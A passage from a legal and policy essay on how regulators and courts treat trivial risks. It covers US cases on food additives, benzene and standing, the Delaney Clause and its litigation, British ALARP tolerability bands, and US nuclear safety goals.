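Shortly before *Alabama Power*, Leventhal applied the same idea to plastic drinks bottles. The bottles contained small amounts of acrylonitrile, a chemical left over from manufacture. The law defined a food additive partly as a substance that someone could reasonably expect to become a component of food, and it required proof that an additive was safe before its use. In 1977 the FDA banned bottles made with acrylonitrile after tests showed that it harmed laboratory animals.

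The manufacturers had developed a new bottle with only 3.3 parts per million of acrylonitrile in its walls. Their tests could detect as little as 10 parts per billion in the drink, but detected none. FDA's commissioner replied that some must have passed into the drink. He estimated the amount using data from older bottles that contained more acrylonitrile, but also wrote that any migration was enough to make a substance an additive.

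The second law of thermodynamics implies that any two substances in contact will diffuse into each other to some extent, so if a single molecule were enough to make a packaging material a food additive, all packaging materials would be food additives. Leventhal's opinion in *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979) therefore required FDA to show, with a fair degree of confidence, that a substance enters food in "more than insignificant amounts". Those amounts can be too small to detect if FDA can project them from reliable data. The commissioner could also disregard migration so slight that it clearly raised no concern for health.

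While the case was before the court, chemists lowered the detection limit a hundredfold, to 0.1 parts per billion. Monsanto then conceded that acrylonitrile migrated from its bottle containing 3.3 parts per million of the chemical, but argued that none would migrate from a bottle containing less than 0.1 parts per million. The court sent the case back so that FDA could consider the new evidence. A rule based on detection alone would have changed as the equipment improved, as FDA had already discovered with drug residues in meat.

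The opinion allowed FDA to ignore negligible amounts but did not require it to. Leventhal wrote that courts would not review a refusal to make an exemption unless there was bad faith or some other extraordinary circumstance. In 1995 FDA used this discretion to adopt its "threshold of regulation" rule, which lets a manufacturer seek an exemption from the usual food-additive procedure if a packaging substance would make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. The rule excludes known carcinogens.

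### Benzene and significant risk

In 1980 the Supreme Court went further and held that an agency could not regulate a risk until it had found the risk significant. The case concerned benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little direct evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million, but it assumed that a carcinogen has no safe dose and set the limit at the lowest level that industry could feasibly meet.

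OSHA relied on a section of its statute that requires it to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health. Another section defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court read the two together. They reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk before it could lower the limit.

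Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the four, feared that OSHA's approach could let it order costly controls for a great many substances without estimating how much harm any of them did. Its research arm had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens. He also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own theory consistently. It did not require medical examinations for workers exposed to less than 0.5 parts per million, largely because the benefit would have been too small to justify the cost.

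OSHA did receive a numerical estimate from an industry witness, who calculated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the figure as too low to fit the deaths already on record, and said it could not produce a reliable one of its own. If the same 30,000 people worked for 45 years at that rate, 15 would die, or 1 in 2,000. This is close to the level that Stevens went on to suggest a reasonable person might consider significant, even though the risk sounds negligible in the witness's terms.

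Stevens illustrated the requirement with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He did not say where between these odds a risk becomes significant, and insisted that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket".

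The risks in the two examples are closer than they look, because the first is for one drink and the second is for a long course of exposure. Five drinks a day for 70 years is about 128,000 drinks. At a risk of one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 8,000, which reduces the million-fold gap between the examples to a factor of about eight.

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk, but he did not think it always had to quantify the risk. He would also have required the costs to bear a reasonable relationship to the benefits. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule for a different reason. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to OSHA. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who joined Stevens, cited *Alabama Power* as support for an inherent authority not to regulate de minimis risks.

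Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three other justices, argued that the plurality had invented the requirement. Congress had told OSHA to protect every employee from material impairment, and in the same sentence had limited that duty to what was feasible. OSHA had heard 95 witnesses and found that a lower exposure limit would save lives, but the science did not allow it to say how many. Marshall objected that requiring numbers in such a case would make workers bear the risk of scientific ignorance. Stevens answered that OSHA could use cautious assumptions and did not have to wait for certainty or for deaths.

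In 1981 the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not also have to show that the benefits of a toxic-substance standard justified its costs. Once OSHA finds a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as is feasible. OSHA has generally treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life, the figure Stevens offered as an illustration, as clearly significant. When it reissued the 1-part-per-million benzene limit in 1987, it estimated that career-long exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 deaths per 1,000 workers. The new limit still left a risk of 10 per 1,000, but OSHA judged that lower exposures were not feasible. OSHA thus uses the 1 in 1,000 figure to decide when to start regulating and does not require every workplace to reach it.

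The outcome partly bears out Marshall's prediction that, on a lenient reading, OSHA could adopt the same limit after a fuller analysis, but workers waited nine years from the first final rule to the second. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out OSHA's limits for 428 substances because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each one. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law review comment, called the benzene decision a major setback for the agency. Courts are only one reason that carcinogens escape regulation. Aaron (2026), in *The Deregulation of Cancer*, reviewed seven American regimes and concluded that their weakness came primarily from Congress.

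### The size of the benefit forgone

*Alabama Power* requires an agency to show that regulating a risk would gain almost nothing before exempting it, while the benzene decision requires OSHA to show that a risk is significant before regulating it. If a risk is poorly understood, an agency may be unable to show either.

The tests also measure different things. *Alabama Power* concerns the benefit the public would lose through the exemption, which depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people are exposed and how much of the risk a rule would remove. The same individual risk may therefore be a trifle in a village but not across a whole country. A large risk can also fall within the exemption, at least in principle, if the proposed rule would not reduce it.

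OSHA's benchmark concerns the risk to one worker. A 1 in 1,000 risk can count as significant in a trade with 100 workers, where 0.1 deaths would be expected over their careers. A 1 in 100,000 risk falls well below the benchmark even in a workforce of 10 million, where it would mean 100 deaths. Stevens did not settle whether he meant individual risk or total deaths, since his examples gave the odds for one person while the industry estimate he discussed gave deaths across the workforce.

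### How much added risk allows someone to sue

A similar question arises before a federal court considers whether an agency broke the law. The person suing must have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury. If an agency's decision only makes an injury slightly more likely, judges must decide whether the added risk is enough for standing.

In 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged an EPA rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so increases exposure to the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Estimates of the added lifetime risk to one person ranged from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000. The D.C. Circuit first dismissed the case, then changed its mind on rehearing. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges could infer from these estimates that two to four members would develop skin cancer because of the rule.

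This reasoning turns an individual risk into a population risk, so a large organisation could sue over a risk that might be too small for any one member to sue over alone. The D.C. Circuit soon became more cautious. In 2007 the consumer group Public Citizen argued that a federal standard for tyre-pressure monitors was too weak and would lead to more crashes. The court required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after the increase. Under this test, a tenfold rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 could fail because the final probability is still low. The court dismissed the case in 2008 after considering the group's statistics. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court made the methyl bromide reasoning harder to use by refusing to accept a statistical likelihood that some unidentified member of a group would be harmed.

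In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the federal appeals court in New York let Michael Baur challenge a policy that allowed meat from cattle too sick to stand into the food supply. Baur objected to the risk of mad cow disease. He did not have to prove that the disease had reached American herds, where the Agriculture Department announced the first case a week after the ruling. The judges reasoned that a plaintiff need show less probability of harm when the harm would be more severe, and the human form of the disease is fatal.

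In *False Certainty* (2013), the law professor Diana Winters prefers the New York approach. She argues that judges who demand a number for the added risk must then decide how much is acceptable, the kind of legislative choice that standing rules are meant to keep from them. The demand can also force plaintiffs to prove much of their case before the court agrees to hear it. Winters would require a credible risk that affects the plaintiff in particular, and would leave courts to screen out frivolous cases by other means.

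A strict test for who can sue over a small risk serves a purpose, since almost any safety rule leaves millions of people at slightly greater risk than a stricter rule would. But it can leave an agency's errors unchallenged when a small risk is spread over many people. A person's cancer risk could be high enough to make EPA consider tighter standards, yet too low for that person to sue on that basis alone. Neighbours of a polluting plant can often get around this by showing a more immediate injury, such as giving up swimming in a river because they reasonably fear its pollution.

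### After Loper Bright

From 1984 to 2024, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency can therefore no longer defend an exemption by saying that the statute is unclear and its reading is reasonable.

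The de minimis power does not depend on *Chevron*, which came five years after *Alabama Power*. In *Wisconsin v. Wrigley* (1992), the Supreme Court treated the de minimis maxim as a background legal principle that applies to all statutes unless the legislature indicates otherwise. On this view, a judge who allows an exemption is interpreting the statute rather than deferring to the agency. No leading decision appears to have abandoned the *Alabama Power* test because of *Loper Bright*.

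The end of *Chevron* deference matters more to agencies that want exemptions too large to justify as trifles. When EPA drafted a rule in 2002 to excuse some changes at old plants from permit requirements, it moved away from a de minimis justification and towards a *Chevron* one. The final rule excused equipment replacements costing up to 20 per cent of the value of the unit. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in 2006, even under *Chevron*, because the statute covered "any physical change". An agency trying this now would have to persuade the judges that its reading of the statute is the best one, or show that the exempted changes do almost no harm. *Loper Bright* left in place the more deferential review of factual findings, so courts may still defer somewhat to an agency's finding that a gain is trivial if it has good evidence.

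## The Delaney Clause and the refusal of an exception for carcinogens

The Delaney Clause is the best-known American statute under which courts have refused to allow a de minimis exemption. It bars FDA from approving additives that cause cancer in people or animals, and it specifies no dose or level of risk. FDA spent years narrowing the range of substances the clause covered. In 1986 the agency claimed a general power to ignore trivial cancer risks, but a court rejected the claim and told the agency to seek that power from Congress.

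### Three bans without a quantity

The clause is named after James Delaney, a congressman from New York, and has three versions. The first, from 1958, covers food additives. FDA may not treat an additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer" in people or animals that eat it, or in other appropriate tests. Congress passed a nearly identical ban for colour additives in 1960 and a separate provision for animal drugs in 1968. The animal drug version exempts drugs that leave "no residue" in food, and FDA came to interpret "no residue" as meaning a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million.

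Delaney was reacting in part to FDA's decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a Ninth Circuit pesticide case, quotes his complaint that this decision had opened a door that should be "slammed shut and locked". FDA's parent department at first thought a special rule for cancer was unnecessary because its bill already required proof that an additive was safe.

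By 1960 the department's secretary, Arthur Flemming, was defending the ban because nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He told Congress that scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer in test animals but had no reliable basis for judging anything beyond that. He added that people already faced some unavoidable carcinogens, which made it more important to keep out those that manufacturers added on purpose. If science found a way to set safe levels, he said, the department would ask Congress for the authority to use it. Mantel and Bryan published their method for calculating a "virtually safe" dose the following year.

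### More carcinogens, in smaller traces

Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, identifies two assumptions behind the ban: that few additives cause cancer, and that those few seriously threaten public health. Merrill had been FDA's chief lawyer in the mid-1970s, when both assumptions were weakening. In 1957 a National Cancer Institute scientist who favoured a ban could name only four direct food additives and eight food colours as suspected carcinogens. By 1978, according to the cosmetics industry, laboratories had found more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The institute tested about 200 chemicals over eight years and found 60 per cent of them carcinogenic, although the testers may have picked the more suspicious ones.

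Many carcinogens also occur naturally in food or form when people cook it. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto attributed nearly a third of cancers to diet, but no more than 1 per cent to chemical additives, including pesticides.

Meanwhile, chemists were finding additives where they had previously found none. Until 1955 they usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. When FDA researchers surveyed American food between 1980 and 1982, they found 60 chemicals, 39 of them below that limit.

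FDA responded by narrowing the ban's coverage. It decided that polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), carcinogenic industrial pollutants that were reaching fish through rivers, were not food additives because they served no purpose in food. In 1973 it proposed letting farmers add selenium, a nutrient, to animal feed, and later approved this use, even though high doses had caused liver tumours in laboratory animals. FDA reasoned that the tumours appeared only after selenium had damaged the liver, and that no damage occurred below 0.5 parts per million. Merrill found that by 1988 the agency had relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food.

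FDA found no such way to exempt saccharin, a sweetener that caused tumours in rats in a Canadian study. It proposed a ban in 1977, and consumers, food companies and doctors who treated diabetic children protested. Congress suspended the ban for two years and then kept renewing the suspension.

### Impurities and packaging

In 1982 chemists using a newer technique found p-toluidine, an animal carcinogen, in a dye called Green No. 5, at about one or two parts per million. FDA had tested the dye as a whole, and it had not caused cancer in animals. The agency concluded that the Delaney Clause did not apply, and assessed the impurity under the ordinary requirement that a colour be safe. It estimated that users would take in at most 50 billionths of a gram of p-toluidine a day. One method gave a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 30 million, and another 1 in 300 million.

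Glenn Scott challenged FDA's approval of the additive, arguing that no amount of a carcinogen is safe. The Sixth Circuit upheld the approval in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984). It accepted the agency's view that Congress meant to ban an additive only if the additive itself caused cancer, and that Congress knew additives might contain traces of carcinogens too small for ordinary tests to detect.

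This reading gives the clause a cutoff that Congress never wrote. A test group of 50 animals cannot reliably detect an added risk much below 1 in 10, so a dye can contain a carcinogen and still pass. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on whether the carcinogen is an impurity tested as part of the dye or the dye's main ingredient.

FDA's 1995 exemption for packaging substances works in a similar way, since the Delaney Clause doesn't apply to a substance that isn't regulated as a food additive. The threshold is 0.5 parts per billion in the diet, or 1.5 millionths of a gram a day for someone who consumes 3 kilograms of food and drink daily. FDA excludes known carcinogens from the exemption, along with substances whose chemical structure suggests they might cause cancer. It accepts a carcinogenic impurity only if the dose that gives tumours to half the test animals is at least 6.25 milligrams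 per kilogram of body weight a day.

Suppose that an impurity of exactly that potency made up the whole 0.5 parts per billion. A person weighing 60 kilograms would take in 0.000025 milligrams per kilogram a day. On a straight line down to zero, the lifetime risk would be

0.5 × 0.000025 ÷ 6.25 = 0.000002,

or 2 in a million. If the impurity were a tenth of the substance, the risk would be 2 in 10 million.

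### Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19

In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin, hair and nails. It acknowledged that both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It admitted that a literal reading of the Delaney Clause would forbid both dyes, but claimed inherent authority to exempt any additive with a lifetime risk below one in a million.

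The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. By one estimate, a person who eats one peanut containing the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, every 250 days runs a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. The risk from the red dye was a ninth of that. The judges wrote that if the statute allowed any de minimis exception, this looked like a case for it.

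They nevertheless ruled against FDA. Under the clause, a colour "shall not be listed" once the agency finds that it induces cancer. For every other kind of hazard, the neighbouring provision requires FDA to weigh exposure, cumulative effects and safety factors. Congress therefore knew how to give the agency discretion, and withheld it for cancer.

The legislative history also weighed against an exception. In 1960 scientists had asked a House committee to let the secretary permit a minute amount of a carcinogen if experts thought it probably harmless. The committee refused, saying this would weaken the ban. FDA argued that Congress had refused an exception only for doses too low to cause any cancer, and had not considered risks that were real but tiny. The court thought this argument hurt FDA's case, because if Congress would not allow a dose that experts believed carried no risk, it would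 hardly have allowed one that carried some.

FDA also could not justify the exemption as a way to save effort, which is a common reason for ignoring small risks. It had learned that the risks were trivial only by completing the animal tests and then a full risk assessment, so the exemption took more work than a ban.

After the lawsuit began, FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art that did not cover a dye with a trivial risk. The judges noted that the agency had originally said the opposite. They also pointed out that animal tests have always used high doses, because a few animals tested over a short period must stand in for millions of people.

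Merrill also objects that, under FDA's reading, the Delaney Clause would never change the outcome. An additive with more than an insignificant cancer risk would already fail the general safety requirement, and one with an insignificant risk would pass both that requirement and the clause.

The court reached its conclusion "with some reluctance", partly because the ban could make people less safe. A cosmetics company that could not use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might replace it with one that carried a 1 in 10 million risk of some other kind of poisoning. Nobody seems to have mentioned this possibility to Congress. The judges could still see why legislators might have chosen a flat rule. Legislators feared cancer intensely, and several thought that colours had little value except for appearance. They also expected FDA to return to Congress if the rule worked badly. The court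 wrote that this moment "may well have arrived", but that only Congress could act on it.

The cosmetics trade association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In its brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), the Department of Justice defended FDA's science but advised the Court to wait for a case on food additives. It argued that the two risk figures were theoretical, since FDA had made a worst-case assumption at every stage in order "greatly to overstate the risk". It said that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from either dye.

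For the orange dye, the claim follows from the estimate itself. If all of the roughly 245 million Americans of the time had used it for life, the chance of even one case would have been about 1 in 80. For the red dye, the same calculation gives 27 cases, so the claim holds only if the estimate is at least several dozen times too high. The brief gave no figure for how much the estimate overstated the risk. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

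### Pesticides in processed food

The D.C. Circuit had ruled only on colours, and EPA was soon defending a similar exemption for pesticides. EPA set limits on pesticide residues in raw crops by weighing risks against benefits, even for carcinogens. A "flow-through" rule allowed residues in processed food up to the raw crop's limit. If processing concentrated the residue above that limit, the law treated the excess as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied.

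If the limit for a carcinogenic pesticide on grapes was 7 parts per million, raisins with 7 parts per million would be legal, while raisins with 8 would be illegal, however small the risk. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences study found that a pesticide's concentration during processing might have little to do with its risk of causing cancer. The clause could therefore remove a pesticide that became concentrated in raisins and leave a more dangerous one that didn't become concentrated.

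In 1988 EPA announced that it would tolerate carcinogenic residues above the raw-crop limit if the risk was negligible. According to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, this generally meant a lifetime risk of one in a million or less. Under this policy, EPA declined to withdraw approvals for the pesticides benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, overturned the decision in 1992. EPA argued that Congress had not meant to regulate pesticides so rigidly, but the judges noted that Aramite, which had prompted the clause, was a pesticide. They said EPA was asking them to approve a more enlightened system than the one Congress had enacted.

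The Supreme Court left the ruling in place in 1993. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. The ruling could also affect fresh food, because EPA's policy was to cancel the raw-crop limit for any pesticide that could not be approved for the processed version of the crop.

Some of these bans could have been avoided without changing the law. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) describes how makers of mancozeb showed that raisin processors now washed the fruit, which left less residue on raisins than on unprocessed grapes. EPA then agreed that mancozeb on raisins needed no separate approval. Turner, a lawyer who defends the clause, also suggests that EPA could have raised its limits for raw crops.

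Congress settled the matter with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed the House by 417 votes to none. The act removed all pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. It replaced the ban with a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. A committee report interpreted that standard, for carcinogens, as a lifetime risk of one in a million. The act also called for an additional tenfold safety margin for infants and children, and required EPA to consider combined exposures.

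Congress left all three versions of the Delaney Clause in force for everything except pesticide residues, though many newspapers reported that it had repealed the clause. A separate bill to replace all three with a negligible-risk standard never came to a committee vote. For raw crops, the new act could be stricter than the old law, which had let EPA accept larger cancer risks for the sake of a cheap and plentiful food supply.

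### Red No. 3

Red No. 3 is a synthetic dye that gives sweets and icing a cherry colour. When the D.C. Circuit decided *Public Citizen v. Young*, FDA had approved the dye permanently for food and swallowed medicines, but only provisionally for cosmetics and medicines applied to the skin. Rats given the dye had developed thyroid tumours. FDA was still studying whether the dye caused the tumours indirectly, by disturbing the thyroid. The court declined to decide whether the Delaney Clause would apply to a dye that caused tumours only in this way.

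In 1990 FDA ended the provisional approval because of the rat tumours. It left the permanent approval in place, so for the next 35 years companies could put the dye in icing but not in face powder. In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned FDA to end its use in food and swallowed medicines too. The agency agreed in an order published in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug companies until 18 January 2028. FDA has since urged food companies to finish sooner.

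FDA revoked the dye's approval "as a matter of law", without claiming that the dye was dangerous to people. In a statement on the order, FDA (2025) explained that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that people typically consume far less than the rats did. FDA also said that claims that the dye in food and medicines puts people at risk "are not supported by the available scientific information".

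The FDA had taken the same view in 2018, when it withdrew approval for several synthetic flavourings. It said the clause applied regardless of how likely a chemical was to cause cancer, and regardless of whether the way it caused tumours in animals was relevant to humans. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's treatment of selenium in 1973, when it declined to apply the clause because of the way the tumours arose. The 2018 order left the same chemicals legal where they occur naturally, such as pyridine in coffee and pulegone in peppermint.

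Advocacy groups have continued to use the clause. In January 2024 FDA gave notice of a petition to end the use of four solvents in food, including methylene chloride, which some companies use to decaffeinate coffee. FDA had refused to ban that use in 1985 because it considered the risk trivial, and a court dismissed a challenge as premature.

### The case for a flat ban

Under the Delaney Clause, regulators can avoid the most disputed parts of a risk assessment. For ethylene oxide, the choice of toxicity value changed the estimated risk by a factor of about two thousand. FDA does not need a toxicity value to apply the clause, because it only has to find that the substance causes cancer in animals. Turner argues that this divides the work properly, with scientists establishing the facts and Congress deciding how much risk the public should accept.

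A flat ban also makes it harder for officials to give way under pressure. In 1979 the FDA and the Agriculture Department feared that nitrite, a common meat preservative, would prove carcinogenic, and wanted to phase it out if it did. The attorney general replied that once the departments found it carcinogenic, only Congress could allow its continued use. Legislators who want an exception, as they did for saccharin, have to vote for it openly.

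A flat rule can still be weakened through disputes over its terms. FDA had to ban any additive found to induce cancer, so it argued about what was an additive and what counted as inducing cancer. The ban also depends on which chemicals scientists have tested. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 1984 that, of 8,627 substances used in food, 46 per cent had no toxicity data and only 5 per cent had enough for a complete assessment. An untested additive already in use could therefore stay on the market, while FDA had to ban a thoroughly tested dye with a risk of 1 in 19 billion.

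The burden of such a ban depends largely on what people can use instead. Legislators in 1960 thought consumers could easily do without a particular shade of lipstick, and a baker can colour icing with something other than Red No. 3. In 1977 saccharin was the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, and Congress took just seven months to stop the FDA from banning it.

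## Tolerability bands in industrial and nuclear safety

The Delaney Clause bans a carcinogenic additive however small the risk. British safety law rarely bans a risk outright, but it requires employers to consider almost every one. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the act, sorts risks into three bands to decide how much to demand of an employer.

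HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the fullest account of the bands. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. A risk between these limits is tolerable if the employer assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews it as knowledge and technology change. HSE calls these figures guidelines and has a separate criterion for single accidents that could kill many people.

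A worker who spent 40 years at the upper limit would have about a 1 in 25 chance of dying from the job. Someone who spent 70 years at the lower boundary would have a risk of 7 in 100,000, which is near the top of the range the US Environmental Protection Agency uses for cancer. A risk that British inspectors regard as insignificant could therefore lead an American air-pollution official to consider tighter standards.

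### From Sizewell to the rest of industry

The bands originated in the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, wrote in his 1986 report that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992).

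HSE distinguished "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit and expect someone to keep it under review. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

The worker limit of 1 in 1,000 was roughly the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It chose 1 in a million for the lowest band because that was about the risk of being electrocuted at home, a risk that does not change how people behave.

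Two of these reasons rest on what people already tolerate, which is weak evidence of what they should tolerate. A miner, for example, may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby. The factor of ten between the limits for workers and the public is a round number. A later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point proposed a public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted that figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, where it was broadly achievable, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants generally.

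HSE conceded in 2001 that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 a year in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction, so the average risk in construction could have risen about twentyfold before reaching the limit. Most workers therefore depend on the duty to reduce tolerable risks for their protection.

### An ALARP decision in numbers

The test for that duty comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. A miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed on him. The Coal Board argued that it could not reasonably shore up every road in its mines, but it failed to show that the cost of securing this one was out of proportion to the danger. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there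 is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

As a calculation, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is greater than

*F* × *V* × *N* × *d* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of people protected, *d* is the cut in each person's annual risk of death, *T* is the number of years the measure lasts, *V* is the value placed on preventing one death, and *F* is the disproportion factor.

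Suppose 50 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of dying in an explosion, and a new pressure-relief system would cut that risk to 1 in 50,000 for 20 years. The system would prevent 50 × 0.00008 × 20 = 0.08 deaths. British government departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is about £160,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any system that cost more than this.

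Neither Parliament nor the courts have set a value for *F*. At the Sizewell inquiry the nuclear inspectorate suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers, and between 2 and 10 for the public depending on the size of the risk. With a factor of 3, the employer would have to spend up to £480,000. The employer would have to install a system costing £300,000, even though that is nearly twice its benefit, but not one costing £1 million.

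Decisions seldom depend on this sum alone. HSE usually expects an employer to follow established good practice, and uses calculation where good practice does not settle the matter. Some measures also move a risk from one group to another. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of a large tank. This makes the neighbours safer but puts the workers who change the drums in more danger, so the employer must subtract the added risk to the workers from the benefit.

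### Whether the duty ends in the lowest band

In 1992 HSE wrote that for risks below one in a million a year, it would not be reasonable to consider improvements that involved a cost, so long as existing precautions continued. In 2001 it said that it would not usually ask for further measures in this band, but that employers must still reduce risks wherever this is reasonably practicable. The later statement fits the 1974 act better, since the act sets no level of risk below which this duty ends.

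The duty usually requires little spending at this level of risk. If the 50 workers already face a risk of only one in a million a year, a measure that halves it for 20 years prevents 0.0005 deaths, worth £1,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer must still install a £500 guard but can refuse to spend £10,000. Inspectors therefore use one in a million as a cutoff for their attention, but the employer's duty continues below it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses British reactors, applies its own lowest benchmarks in the same way.

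HSE has also acted on some risks in the lowest band. In the late 1990s the average risk to the public from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because the danger fell on their tenants and was easy to prevent.

A duty with no lower limit can be expensive if people are afraid to rely on the calculation. The 1974 act makes an accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and it may have to do so after somebody has died. This gives a company reason to spend more than the calculation requires, and an inspector has little to gain by telling it to stop. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-appointed review led by the economist John Fingleton, criticised nuclear regulators and companies for often applying ALARP without a sense of proportion, which it thought added cost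 and delay for very small gains in safety. It wanted clearer guidance on when a risk is already low enough.

### The American reactor safety goals

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its reactor safety goals on the risks Americans already faced. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident and, separately, to their risk of dying from cancer.

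About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time. One thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million, which became the goal for prompt death from a reactor accident, averaged over people living within a mile of the plant. About 19 in 10,000 died of cancer each year, and the same fraction gives a goal of about 2 in a million for fatal cancers caused by the plant, averaged over people living within ten miles.

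Nobody can check these figures by counting deaths, so the NRC also adopted targets for accident frequencies that engineers can estimate from a plant's design. The main target is a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A second is a frequency below 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

A neighbour's annual risk is the frequency of the accident multiplied by the chance that it kills them. A plant at the core-damage target meets the cancer goal if a typical neighbour's chance of a fatal cancer after core damage is no more than 2 in 100. In NRC studies, that chance is about 4 in 1,000, which gives an annual risk of 4 in 10 million, a fifth of the goal. A plant at the large-release target meets the prompt-death goal if a neighbour's chance of prompt death after a large release is no more than 5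 in 100. In the studies, that chance is about 3 in 100, which gives an annual risk of 3 in 10 million.

The core-damage target looks less strict for the country as a whole, because about 95 American reactors exactly at the target would together have one core-damage accident roughly every century. The goals also cover only deaths. The 2011 Fukushima accident displaced more than 100,000 people but caused no known prompt deaths from radiation, so a similar accident would hardly count against the first goal.

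A goal defined as a fraction of other risks also becomes looser as those risks grow. Accidents killed more than 6 in 10,000 Americans in 2023, largely because of drug overdoses, so the 1986 formula would now allow a prompt-death risk of nearly 7 in 10 million. Reactors have not become safer or more useful in a way that would justify the increase. In practice, the NRC has kept the original number and treats it as a target, so a plant that misses it does not automatically lose its licence.

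### Trivial doses and "below regulatory concern"

The safety goals apply to power reactors, but smoke detectors, hospital waste and scrap metal also give off very weak radiation. Radiation regulators exempt many such sources if the dose is trivial. They measure dose in sieverts or, in the United States, in rem. One rem is 10 millisieverts, and one millirem is 10 microsieverts.

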